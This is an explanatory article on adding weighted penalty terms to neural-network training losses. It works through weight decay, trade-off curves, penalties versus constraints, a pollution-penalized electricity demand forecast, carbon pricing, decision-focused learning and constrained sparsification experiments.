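# Penalty terms in a neural network's loss function as a way to encode several goals

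## What a weighted penalty in a training loss is

Training a neural network means minimizing a number called the loss, which usually measures prediction error. A penalty term is a second quantity that the network's designers add to the loss, so that training minimizes the two together. The designers multiply the penalty by a number they choose, the penalty weight, which sets how much of one they trade for the other. The penalty might measure the pollution that follows from a demand forecast, the number of parameters left in a network, or the harm in a chatbot's answers.

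Designers can also set a limit on the second quantity, or treat the whole task as a sequential decision problem, a series of decisions whose consequences count. One view is that several goals usually belong in this last form. Judging that view requires knowing what the penalty does during training.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in data, such as the pixels of a photograph or last week's sales, and outputs a prediction. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by some parameters, adds others, and passes the results through simple nonlinear functions. Training searches for parameter values that bring the predictions close to known answers, and the loss measures how far off the predictions are. For house price forecasts, the loss is usually the average squared difference between the forecast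 and the actual price.

Nobody can solve for the best parameter values directly, so training lowers the loss in small steps. Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a lecture for beginners, compares the procedure to being lost in foggy mountains and repeatedly taking a few steps in the steepest downhill direction until the ground is level. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent subtracts from each parameter its slope times a small number called the learning rate.

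The lecture works through one such step on a network with four parameters. The network predicts −2 where the right answer is 0, for a loss of 2. One parameter starts at 1 with a slope of 4, so at a learning rate of 0.05 it drops to 0.8. After all four parameters are updated, the prediction is −0.935 and the loss is 0.437. For larger networks, backpropagation computes the slopes by starting at the loss and working back through the network. This backward pass takes a small constant multiple of the computation needed for one prediction, however many parameters there are.

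### Adding the second goal

The general form is

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty,

where λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, zero or larger. It is a case of the weighted sum, in which designers multiply each of several goals by a weight and add the results. Peitz and Hotegni (2024), in *Multi-objective Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, convert one into the other: error with weight 1/(1+λ) and penalty with weight λ/(1+λ). The conversion divides everything by the same number, so the lowest point stays where it was.

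The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. The gradient of the total loss is therefore the gradient of the error plus λ times the gradient of the penalty, and Sakaridis (2025), in *You Only Train Once*, writes out the same rule for any number of terms. The smallest possible example has one parameter, θ. Let the error be ½(θ − 4)², which is lowest at θ = 4, and let the penalty be ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Their slopes are θ − 4 and θ. At θ = 2 the error has slope −2, which pushes θ up, and the penalty has slope 2, which pushes it down. With a learning rate of 0.1, λ decides the direction of the step:

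| λ | Slope of error | λ × slope of penalty | Total slope | θ after one step | Where θ settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2.1 | 2.67 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.33 |

Gradient descent stops where the gradients of the two loss terms cancel, which in this example is at θ = 4/(1 + λ). Training never changes λ. Sakaridis describes the standard practice, which is to train the network at several values of λ and compare the results on held-out data.

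Designers use this formula for three different purposes, and the purpose matters when judging whether a given λ is good.

### Regularization

Sometimes the penalty is only a means to better predictions. The best-known example is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared parameters ("weight" is an older word for a parameter). *Weight Decay*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains it with two thermometers that hang side by side. A model that multiplies the readings by 1 and 1 and a model that multiplies them by 501 and −499 agree whenever the thermometers agree. When the readings differ slightly, the second model magnifies the difference several hundredfold. It may still fit a small set of training data slightly better, by luck. But its squared parameters add up to 500,002, against 2 for the first model, so even a tiny λ gives the first model the lower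 total loss.

The textbook also trains a model with 200 inputs on only 300 invented examples. Without the penalty, the model memorized noise, and its loss on fresh data ended between 1.08 and 1.80 across four software versions, compared with 1.5 for a constant guess. With λ at one third, the loss ended between 0.75 and 1.04. Stopping early would have achieved much of that gain with less training, since the unpenalized model's loss had reached 0.81 to 1.03 after two or three passes through the data before getting worse. In practice, the penalty removed the need to know when to stop.

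Language-model developers also rely on weight decay. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls it a standard technique for keeping parameters stable in size and limiting overfitting, the memorizing of training data. In that study, ordinary language models that went through the same billion tokens (pieces of text) 96 times performed far worse without weight decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that larger weight decay in the first phase of training lets a model gain more from later training, sometimes even when the model looks worse at the end of that phase.

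Under plain gradient descent, adding the penalty to the loss is algebraically the same as shrinking every parameter by a small fraction at each step. AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer, shrinks the parameters directly, without a penalty in the loss.

In these examples, the second "goal" of keeping parameters small is only a means to better predictions on new data, so the engineer can pick whichever λ gives the best predictions.

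### Preferences and the trade-off curve

In other cases, designers want less of the second quantity for its own sake but have no particular level in mind. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, count such soft preferences among the cases where a penalty is often the natural choice. No single model is then best, though some trade off the two quantities better than others.

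Suppose a company has trained four models to label photographs on a phone, and cares about both their error rate and their memory use. The last three columns of this invented example give the weighted sum, error + λ × memory, with memory in hundreds of megabytes.

| Model | Error (%) | Memory (MB) | Sum at λ = 0.1 | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 900 | 4.9 | 13.0 | 31.0 |
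| B | 5 | 400 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 17.0 |
| C | 7 | 450 | 7.45 | 11.5 | 20.5 |
| D | 9 | 150 | 9.15 | 10.5 | 13.5 |

Model C is a poor choice because B makes fewer errors and is smaller. In Peitz and Hotegni's terms, B dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution dominates it, so any solution that is better on one goal is worse on another. Among these four models, A, B and D are Pareto-optimal.

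The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. Four models give only a few points, while the full curve would cover every setting of the parameters. It is normally a line for two goals and a surface for three.

The penalty weight λ determines which point on the curve has the lowest sum. That point is A at λ = 0.1, B at λ = 1, and D at λ = 3. A point that gives the lowest sum for some choice of weights is called a supported point. All three are supported here, but other curves contain trade-offs that don't give the lowest sum at any weight. The calculation doesn't show which of the three the company should want, so whoever sets λ makes that choice, whether or not they realize it.

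### Requirements and constraints

Now suppose the phone has 500 megabytes free. Model A does not fit, and its low error is no compensation. The company has a constraint: a requirement that a quantity stay at or below a stated level, whatever the loss. In symbols, the task is to

minimize f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ε,

where f is the prediction error, g the quantity with a limit and ε (epsilon) the limit. Ramirez and colleagues stress that g is then no longer something to optimize. A solution that breaks the limit is inadmissible however well it predicts, and one that meets it earns nothing extra for going further. Models B, C and D all fit on the phone, so the company takes B, which has the lowest error of the three. If the free memory shrank to 200 megabytes it would take D. Fairness gaps, safety levels and computing budgets often come with limits of this sort.

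Designers often use a penalty here as well, and adjust λ until the trained model falls under the limit. In the one-parameter example, if the penalty ½θ² can be at most 2, then θ can be at most 2. The lowest error within that limit is at θ = 2, where training also settled with λ = 1. Ramirez and colleagues give the general result for problems in which error and penalty are both convex (bowl-shaped). Under mild conditions, the solution of the constrained problem also minimizes the weighted sum for some value of λ. The designer still has to find that value, because a limit in megabytes can't be used directly as λ.

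### Decisions over time

A prediction loss scores predictions against known answers. Other systems choose actions that affect the situations they face later, and the standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, an agent might order stock for a shop every morning. The state is the number of units on the shelf, and the action is the size of the order. Because customers are unpredictable, the MDP includes transition probabilities, which give the chance of each stock level tomorrow given today's stock and order. Each evening the agent receives a reward, a single number such as the day's profit. The return is the total reward over a period such as a month, though some versions count later rewards for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "order 20 units when fewer than 10 are left". It can also be random, for instance ordering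 20 units with probability 0.7 and none otherwise. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, even if that means losing money on Monday to have full shelves on Saturday.

Formulating a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP) does not by itself remove penalty weights. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), describes a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it puts in place and a small negative reward for jerky motion. Someone still has to choose the size of that negative reward, so the same weighted sum now appears in the reward instead of the loss.

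### How common the form is, and why

Sakaridis checked the first 20 papers in the online list for CVPR 2024, a large computer-vision conference, and found that 10 train on a weighted sum of losses. This is a rough estimate at best, since the sample is small and comes from one conference. It may undercount penalties in general, because it covers only losses computed from data and so excludes papers whose only extra term is weight decay. Sakaridis also names widely used systems trained this way, including the image translator pix2pix, the object detector DETR and Google's language model PaLM. Degrave and Korshunova, in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), write that such sums are "all over the place", and their examples include image generators and the losses of several reinforcement-learning algorithms.

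The same choice comes up outside the training of networks. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that improves computer programs by generating variants and keeping those that score well. As of July 2026, Google Cloud's documentation page *Multi-objective optimization* uses a stock-keeping example much like the shop above. Users can score a program by a weighted sum, w1 × in-stock rate − w2 × inventory level. They can also score it by the in-stock rate alone and give a large negative score to any program that exceeds an inventory limit. That score is a penalty too, but it has no effect until a program exceeds the limit. AlphaEvolve can work with this sudden drop because it compares scores, whereas gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Users can also keep the metrics separate and track the trade-off curve, for which Google Cloud advises three to five metrics at most. Google Cloud says combined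 weighted scores are the easiest of these options to reason about and debug.

Ramirez and colleagues give three reasons why adding a weighted penalty to the loss is popular for neural networks. It combines several goals into one number, which standard training software can minimize without extra variables or special steps. It requires only that the error and the penalty be differentiable. It also adds little computation to each training step, because a single backward pass yields the gradient of the whole sum. Peitz and Hotegni add that once the goals are one number, any algorithm for minimizing a single loss can be used.

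## A demand forecast penalized for pollution

Because a weighted penalty is so easy to add, an engineer who wants to cut pollution might simply add one to a forecasting network. The following example is constructed, with round numbers. A network forecasts a town's electricity demand for the next day, y, from the weather and the calendar. Its forecast is ŷ ("y-hat"). A coal plant then generates exactly ŷ megawatt-hours (MWh) and emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide for each one. A higher forecast means more coal, so the engineer adds the plant's emissions to the usual squared error:

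loss = (y − ŷ)² + λŷ.

### What the penalty does to the forecast

Demand varies even between days with the same weather, so training minimizes the average loss over many such days. The slope of that average with respect to the forecast is −2(mean demand − ŷ) + λ. Setting it to zero gives the best forecast under this loss:

ŷ = mean demand − λ/2.

With mean demand of 1,000 MWh and λ = 40, the network forecasts 980 MWh because this loss is lowest there. The error of 20 MWh adds 400 to the loss, but the lower forecast reduces the penalty by 800. More data or a larger network would therefore not close the gap.

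The town still uses 1,000 MWh on an average day, whatever the network forecasts. The coal plant delivers 980, so a reserve generator has to supply the other 20. If the reserve is an old unit that emits 1.5 tonnes per MWh, total emissions are 980 + 30 = 1,010 tonnes, compared with 1,000 under an accurate forecast. In that case, the penalty makes the forecast less accurate and increases pollution, and doubling λ would double both the error and the extra emissions. A clean reserve, at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, would bring the total down to 988 tonnes, but only by luck, because the loss doesn't account for the reserve.

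The engineer can't choose this λ the way one chooses λ for weight decay, by picking the value that predicts best on new data, because with plenty of data the most accurate demand forecast comes from setting λ to zero. The engineer needs some other reason to prefer 40 to 4 or 400.

### The units of λ

Squared error is in MWh² and emissions are in tonnes, so λ must be in MWh² per tonne for the two terms to be added. Setting λ = 40 means accepting up to 40 MWh² of extra squared error to avoid one tonne of carbon dioxide. People are unlikely to have a preference about a tradeoff in those units. A manager at the utility may know what a 20 MWh shortfall costs, and a government may put a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide, but neither figure converts into squared megawatt-hours.

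The value of λ also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If demand is restated in gigawatt-hours (1 GWh is 1,000 MWh) while emissions stay in tonnes, squared errors shrink by a factor of a million, so λ must fall from 40 to 0.00004 to give the same forecast. If λ stays at 40, the loss is lowest at a forecast of about minus 20,000 GWh.

Engineers commonly rescale data before training, which hides the problem without removing it. Suppose they divide demand by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, which is 100 MWh. The equivalent λ is then 0.004. If they reuse 0.004 in a second town, where the standard deviation is 200 MWh, the forecast there will be 80 MWh too low instead of 20, because the pollution penalty has unintentionally become four times as strong relative to forecast error.

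### Why measured pollution gives no gradient

The penalty λŷ contains the network's output, so backpropagation can compute its slope. This relies on a simple model of the plant, in which each MWh in the forecast emits one tonne. Using measured emissions instead would have no effect on training, because a measurement is a constant in the loss. For example, if a sensor in the chimney recorded 1,012 tonnes yesterday, adding 40 × 1,012 would raise the loss by 40,480 whatever the parameters are, and every slope would stay the same.

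Computing a gradient requires a differentiable formula that links the network's output to emissions, and actual operating rules often don't fit one. If an operator starts a second plant whenever the forecast passes 1,000 MWh, emissions jump at that point, and the slope on either side doesn't reflect the jump. Methods that compare outcomes, as AlphaEvolve does with whole programs, can use measured pollution directly. Reinforcement learning can too, by trying different actions and estimating which ones score better, though it may need a great many trials.

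The penalty formula also has to be right. When the forecast is below demand, emissions in this example are ŷ + 1.5(y − ŷ), which simplifies to 1.5y − 0.5ŷ. Raising the forecast by 1 MWh therefore cuts emissions by half a tonne, but the engineer's penalty counts it as adding a full tonne. Gradient descent worked correctly, but the slope of the penalty had the wrong sign.

### Putting the trade-off in the decision

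The forecast is an estimate of demand, and the town's pollution depends on how the operator uses it. So suppose the network is trained without the pollution penalty and forecasts 1,000 MWh, and the operator has a coal plant and a gas plant to choose from. Coal costs $30 and emits 1 tonne per MWh, while gas costs $50 and emits 0.4 tonnes. Either plant could supply the whole town.

If the operator counts emissions at a price of p dollars per tonne, coal costs 30 + p and gas costs 50 + 0.4p. The costs are equal when 0.6p = 20, or p ≈ $33.3. Coal is cheaper below that price, and gas is cheaper above it. The price is still a penalty weight in a weighted sum, but it is measured in dollars per tonne, so people can debate what it should be, and it stays the same if demand is restated in GWh.

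| Plan for 1,000 MWh | Fuel cost | Emissions | Total at $20/t | Total at $33.3/t | Total at $50/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coal | $30,000 | 1,000 t | $50,000 | $63,333 | $80,000 |
| Half coal, half gas | $40,000 | 700 t | $54,000 | $63,333 | $75,000 |
| All gas | $50,000 | 400 t | $58,000 | $63,333 | $70,000 |

Suppose the law caps the day's emissions at 700 tonnes. The cheapest plan that complies is half coal and half gas, which costs $40,000. No price makes that plan the only cheapest one. All coal is cheapest at $33.30 and all gas at $33.40, and at the exact switching price every mix costs the same. The half-and-half plan is still a supported point, because it ties for the lowest total at that price.

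The cap does imply a price, which is its Lagrange multiplier. Lowering the cap by one tonne would force the operator to replace 1.67 MWh of coal with gas, at an extra $20 per MWh, which again comes to $33.3. The multiplier is the same for any cap between 400 and 1,000 tonnes, so the operator also needs to know the cap to decide how much coal to burn.

Choosing plants for one day is a decision problem, but not a sequential one. It would become sequential if, for example, the cap covered a whole week, because burning coal on Monday would then leave less of the cap for Friday.

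### Emission dispatch and its penalty factor

Power engineers have long studied the operator's problem under the name of combined economic and emission dispatch. Hussain (2025), in *Green Economic Load Dispatch*, reviews the field and sets out the standard form. The fuel cost of each generator is a quadratic function of its output, and so are its emissions. The operator minimizes

fuel cost + h × emissions,

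while total output matches demand (plus losses in the lines, if the model includes them) and every generator stays within its safe range. The curved costs make a difference. Since the next MWh from a plant gets more expensive as its output rises, a price can now lead to a stable mix of plants, where the straight-line costs above gave all or nothing.

The weight h is called the price penalty factor. *Improved Fitness Dependent Optimizer for Solving Economic Load Dispatch Problem* (2022) gives it in rupees per kilogram, so multiplying it by emissions gives a cost in rupees. To calculate h, the engineer divides each generator's fuel cost at full output by its emissions at full output. The engineer then lists the generators from the lowest ratio to the highest and adds up their capacities in that order until the total covers demand. The ratio of the last generator added is h.

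For the two plants above, the ratios are 30/1 = $30 per tonne for coal and 50/0.4 = $125 per tonne for gas. If the coal plant can supply all 1,000 MWh, the recipe stops at h = $30, which is below the switching price, so the operator burns only coal. If the coal plant can supply only 900 MWh, the recipe moves on to gas, h becomes $125, and the operator burns only gas, even though a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm in both cases. The recipe brings the two terms to a similar size, which helps anyone who has no other way to choose h, but it bases h on fuel cost per tonne emitted, not on how much anyone values avoiding that tonne.

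Some formulations use two weights. *Distributed Optimization with Coupling Constraints in Multi-Cluster Networks* (2022) multiplies fuel cost by χ, and emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides by (1 − χ)δ, where δ is a penalty price and χ is a number between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the two multipliers affects the plan, so the effective price of pollution is δ(1 − χ)/χ, which equals δ only when χ = 0.5. At χ = 0.25, it is three times δ.

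Hussain cites regulators' strict laws and limits on emissions as the reason for including them. Yet the formulation's only constraints concern demand and the generators' ranges. It penalizes emissions but does not cap them, so an operator would have to check afterwards whether the plan complies with the legal limit.

### Official values for a tonne of carbon

Some governments have published their own prices for emissions. The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives the official central value as £273 per tonne for 2025, in 2022 prices, with a range of 50% either way. The value rises to £398 by 2050. These values are used to judge policies and differ from what firms pay for emission permits. For Germany, *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026), a table from the federal environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, gives a 2026 value of €350 per tonne if the welfare of people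 alive today counts for more than that of future generations, and €1,000 if all generations count equally.

US values have changed with the presidency. The reporter Lisa Friedman lists $42 a ton under Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden. In May 2025 the government stopped keeping a uniform estimate. In the memo *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, tells agencies that measure emissions not to put a dollar value on them. Clark argues that the figures are too uncertain and would mislead the public.

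The German pair of numbers shows that the uncertainty is real, but it matters less for some decisions than for others. In the coal and gas example, every value listed above except the one under $5 leads to choosing gas. Leaving emissions out of the comparison has the same effect as pricing them at zero, which leads to choosing coal.

The UK government derives its figure from a limit, much as the 700-tonne cap implied a price of $33.3. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee, it works out how high the value must be for the country to meet its legally binding targets. It doesn't estimate the damage that a tonne does, partly because such estimates are so uncertain.

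### When a price beats a cap

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that a price on pollution can be better than a limit. If a regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the two are equivalent under the usual assumptions, since for each limit there is a price with the same result. Their results can differ when the regulator has to choose before knowing what it will cost firms to cut pollution. Under a limit, firms cut the same amount whatever the cost, while under a price they cut more if cutting turns out to be cheap and less if it turns out to be expensive.

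Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, which is the cost of cutting one more tonne. C″ is how fast that cost rises as firms cut more. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit, and it is negative because each further tonne cut does less good than the one before. The first term is the harm done because the amount of pollution is unpredictable, and the second is the money saved when firms adjust to the true cost. Δ has the same sign as C″ + B″, so a price is better when the marginal benefit is flatter than the marginal cost.

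For example, suppose the regulator wants a cut of 300 tonnes, where marginal cost and marginal benefit are both expected to be $30. Marginal cost rises by $0.10 with each tonne, and the whole curve is equally likely to turn out $10 higher or $10 lower. Each tonne cut is worth $30 regardless of the total cut, so B″ is zero. With a price of $30, firms cut 400 tonnes if costs are low, and the extra 100 tonnes are worth $3,000 and cost $2,500. If costs are high, firms cut only 200 tonnes, which forgoes $3,000 of benefit and saves $3,500. The price beats the cap by $500 in both cases, which matches the formula's 100/(2 × 0.1) = 500. If marginal benefit instead fell by $0.30 with each tonne, Δ would be −$1,000 and the cap would be better.

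For carbon dioxide, the flat case is the realistic one. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) explains that the damage comes from the total stock in the atmosphere, and that emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of it. Each tonne emitted in that period does nearly the same harm however much is emitted in total, so the research it reviews strongly favors a tax over a cap. But if a little more pollution would make a river unfit for swimming, the marginal benefit of cutting pollution is steep around that point, and the 1974 paper recommends controlling the quantity.

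Prices are awkward to use in the coal and gas example because its costs are linear, which makes C″ zero. Weitzman warns that where marginal costs are flat, a tiny miscalculation in the price can lead to a quantity that is far too high or far too low. Here, a ten-cent change in the price moves emissions from 1,000 to 400 tonnes. That jump is harmful if the law sets the 700-tonne figure, because the operator then needs a mix of coal and gas. If each tonne does $190 of damage whatever the total, burning only gas is the right plan.

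Weitzman's result also assumes that the regulator can put probabilities on the costs. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, drops that assumption and judges each policy by its worst expected result across a range of plausible probabilities. Permits then beat taxes when there is severe uncertainty about how steeply the cost of cutting emissions rises. Weitzman's 1974 paper had already noted that uncertainty about that slope favors quantities, and that a price can go disastrously wrong in more situations than a quantity can. A cap only has these advantages if firms obey it. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, points out that a system built to maximize profit will treat the expected fine as a cost of doing business, so a cap backed only by a fine can turn back into a price.

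The comparison carries over to neural networks fairly well. A designer who fixes λ sets the equivalent of a pollution price before knowing how much accuracy the network will lose, while one who fixes a limit sets the equivalent of a cap. A fixed λ is sensible if each further unit of the penalized quantity does about the same harm and the designer can say how much. A limit is better if there is a threshold, such as the memory of a phone. The analogy is weakest where training is quick, because Weitzman's argument depends on regulators having to keep their choice for a while, and someone who can retrain a small network in an hour can look at the result and change λ or the limit.

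### Training the forecast on the cost of the decision

There is a serious objection to the advice so far, which has been to keep the forecast accurate and put the trade-off in the decision. Some forecasting errors have far worse consequences than others, and squared error does not account for the difference.

In a variation on the single-coal-plant example, the operator has to order coal power a day ahead. Each MWh ordered but not needed wastes $30. Each MWh short comes from the reserve at $90, which is $60 more than coal would have cost. Demand averages 1,000 MWh and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 MWh. Since running short costs twice as much as ordering too much, the cheapest order is one that covers demand on two days out of three, or about 1,022 MWh. It saves roughly $160 a day compared with ordering the mean. If emissions also cost $100 a tonne, and the reserve emits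 1.5 tonnes per MWh to the coal plant's 1 tonne, the best order drops to about 995 MWh.

So concern about pollution can justify ordering less than mean demand. Unlike the result of the original penalty, the order of 995 follows from stated prices and the reserve's actual emissions. The operator can have the network forecast the whole range of likely demand, with probabilities, and then calculate the order. Alternatively, the operator can train the network directly on the dollar cost of the order, in which case it outputs an order instead of a forecast of mean demand.

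The second approach is called decision-focused learning. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) developed an influential version for problems where the constraints are known, the costs are unknown, and the total cost is the sum of the decisions weighted by those costs. Their loss is the regret, which is the true cost of the decision that the forecast leads to minus the true cost of the best decision.

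Suppose the operator must forecast the price of gas power and counts carbon at $30 a tonne. Coal then costs $60 per MWh in total and gas costs its price plus $12, so the operator should switch to gas when its price is below $48. The true price is $50. A forecast of $47 is $3 off, but it leads the operator to burn gas at a total of $62 per MWh, a regret of $2 per MWh or $2,000 for the day. A forecast of $70 is $20 off and so has a larger squared error, but it leads the operator to burn coal, which is the correct choice, so its regret is zero.

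Regret brings back the gradient problem. In this example, regret is $2 per MWh for any forecast below $48 and zero for any forecast above, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, describes the loss as typically nonconvex and possibly discontinuous. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a convex substitute called SPO+. Here SPO+ is $4 at a forecast of $47 and falls steadily to zero at $49, so gradient descent can follow its slope past the jump at $48. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, under mild conditions and with enough data, minimizing SPO+ also minimizes the true regret. Grigas also bounds the regret that can remain when SPO+ is nearly but not fully minimized.

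The method has since spread to other fields, including finance. *Smart Predict--then--Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) builds directly on *Smart Predict-then-Optimize* and trains forecasts on the regret of the resulting investments instead of on squared error. It also draws on newer losses that guard against especially bad outcomes.

It is less clear how much the decisions improve. *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024), a survey, reports that training on decisions performs better than forecasting first and deciding afterwards. Elmachtoub and Grigas more cautiously report that the approach could bring significant improvement in their experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios, particularly when the forecasting model was misspecified, meaning too simple or of the wrong form to match reality. When total cost is a weighted sum,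 a model that predicts every expected cost correctly already leads to the best decision, so training on decisions can't improve the decision further. A misspecified model will make some errors, but training on decisions can shift them to where they don't affect the choice.

Training on the decision is therefore sound when the forecast serves one known decision, the cost of that decision includes its real consequences, and someone can defend the prices used. Training doesn't supply those prices; the $30 a tonne in the example was an input, as a cap would have been. The resulting forecasts also go out of date when the prices change. If the carbon price rises from $30 to $50, coal costs $80 per MWh including carbon, and gas costs $70 at its true price of $50 before carbon. The gas forecast of $70, which had zero regret before, now puts the total for gas at $90 and leads the operator to burn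 coal, at a loss of $10,000 a day. An accurate forecast of $50 would have led the operator to choose the right plant at either carbon price.

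## Removing half of a network's parameters: penalty or constraint

Someone who has to meet a cap knows the acceptable level but not the penalty weight that leads to it. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) measures how much work it takes to find that weight when a network has to lose half of its parameters. Engineers remove parameters, which is called sparsification, to make a network smaller and faster, and large networks often lose little accuracy.

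The number of remaining parameters can't serve directly as a penalty, because it changes in jumps and so has no useful slope. Gallego-Posada and colleagues used a workaround from Louizos and colleagues, which attaches a random gate to each group of parameters. A closed gate multiplies its group by zero. Training adjusts the probability that each gate is open. The expected number of open gates changes smoothly with those probabilities, so gradient descent can reduce it. After training, the engineer deletes every group whose gate is usually closed. The share of gates still open is the network's density.

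### Searching for the right weight

The test network was small, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and it learned to recognize handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The target was a density of 50%, give or take one point. The search method was bisection: train once with a λ that is too small and once with one that is too large, try a value halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, and keep halving the interval that contains the target. Ramirez and colleagues repeated the search for their position paper and published each step:

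| Run | λ | Density reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Upper end | 1 | 25.3% |
| 1 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

That makes seven complete training runs, each with 150 passes through the data. The 2022 version of the search took at least six runs. The constrained method of Gallego-Posada and colleagues takes the density itself as an input and needs one run.

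Seven to one somewhat overstates the difference. Gallego-Posada and colleagues concede that bisection is not the best way to search, and an engineer who drew a curve through the first few results would probably need fewer runs. But the researchers had also made the search easier by choosing two end values they knew enclosed the target.

The experiment is about search time, not accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues argue that overshooting the target hurts performance, but their figures don't show that in this experiment. The network with a density of 25.3% classified 99.97% of the training images correctly, the same share as the network with a density of 84.5%.

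### Larger networks

The penalty was much less predictable on a harder task. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. As they raised λ through several orders of magnitude, the density stayed above 80% and then suddenly dropped below 40%. The constrained method reached the densities in between, so networks with those densities do exist.

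Gale and colleagues had earlier run hundreds of experiments with the same kind of penalty on the larger ResNet50, and every network either kept all its parameters or became about as accurate as random guessing. The cause may not have been the penalty itself, because Gallego-Posada and colleagues traced similar trouble in a related network to two other problems. First, the gates' learning rate of 0.1 was too low for them to move far from where they started, and raising it to 6 fixed that. Second, the original method applied weight decay only to parameters behind open gates, so training could reduce the weight-decay penalty by closing gates, which made the networks sparser than intended. Once the researchers stopped weight decay from acting on the gates, density depended on the sparsity limit alone.

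They then trained ResNet50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with a separate density limit for each of 48 layers. Tuning 48 penalty weights by trial and error would be impractical. For comparison, they used magnitude pruning, which removes the groups with the smallest parameters from a trained network and usually requires further training. The full network had an error rate of 23.90%.

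| Target density | Density reached with constraints | Parameters left | Error with constraints | Error with pruning and 20 more passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.58% | 87.07% | 24.97% | 24.68% |
| 70% | 70.36% | 61.91% | 26.98% | 26.14% |
| 50% | 50.70% | 43.15% | 27.89% | 29.16% |
| 30% | 31.44% | 30.16% | 31.71% | 34.74% |

Magnitude pruning meets any target exactly because the engineer chooses how much to delete. It also gave slightly better networks at the 90% and 70% targets, but the constrained method did better for deeper cuts. An engineer who wants only sparsity can therefore avoid both λ and a constraint. Gallego-Posada and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to add a further requirement, such as fairness, to pruning, whereas their method can include it as another constraint.

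All four constrained networks ended above their targets, by up to 1.44 points, so an engineer with a strict limit should aim a little lower. Density also slightly overstates the share of parameters left, because deleting a unit removes its connections to the next layer too. A network with half its gates open kept only 43% of its parameters.

### When no weight works

On MNIST, density fell steadily as λ rose, so a patient search was bound to succeed. In other problems no value of λ leads to the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example with one parameter, x, between 0 and π/2:

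minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1.

As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. If ε = 0.5, the best x is π/6, or about 0.524, and cos x is about 0.866.

The penalized version minimizes cos x + λ sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − λ sin x, is never positive in this range, so the graph is an arch whose lowest point is at one of its ends. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2. If λ is below 1, the penalized answer is π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If λ is above 1, the answer is 0, which meets the limit but has the worst possible value of cos x. The two ends tie at λ = 1, so no λ gives arcsin ε.

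Knowing the Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which the two slopes cancel at the right answer, doesn't help. Here it equals ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.577 for ε = 0.5. With λ = 0.577, the sum has a slope of zero at π/6, but that point is a maximum. The sum there is 1.155, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.577 at x = π/2.

With gradient descent, the outcome also depends on the starting point. x moves down to 0 if tan x starts below λ, and up to π/2 if it starts above λ. So with λ = 1.5, a run that starts at x = 1.2 ends at π/2, although the sum is lower at 0. Raising λ only changes how many starting points lead to each end.

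### The geometry of a weighted sum

The reason is easier to see on a graph with the main loss on the horizontal axis and the penalty on the vertical axis, so that lower left is better on both. All outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and λ sets the line's slope. Minimizing the sum means sliding the line as far toward the lower left as it can go while still touching an achievable outcome. That outcome is the solution.

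If the trade-off curve bows toward the lower left, changing the line's tilt moves the point of contact along the whole curve, so every point is supported. In the cosine example, the curve is a quarter circle that bulges toward the upper right. The sliding line crosses the middle of the arc and last touches it at one of its tips, so the points between the tips are all Pareto-optimal but none is supported. The coal and gas plans fell on a straight line, which is the borderline case, and every mix tied at a single price.

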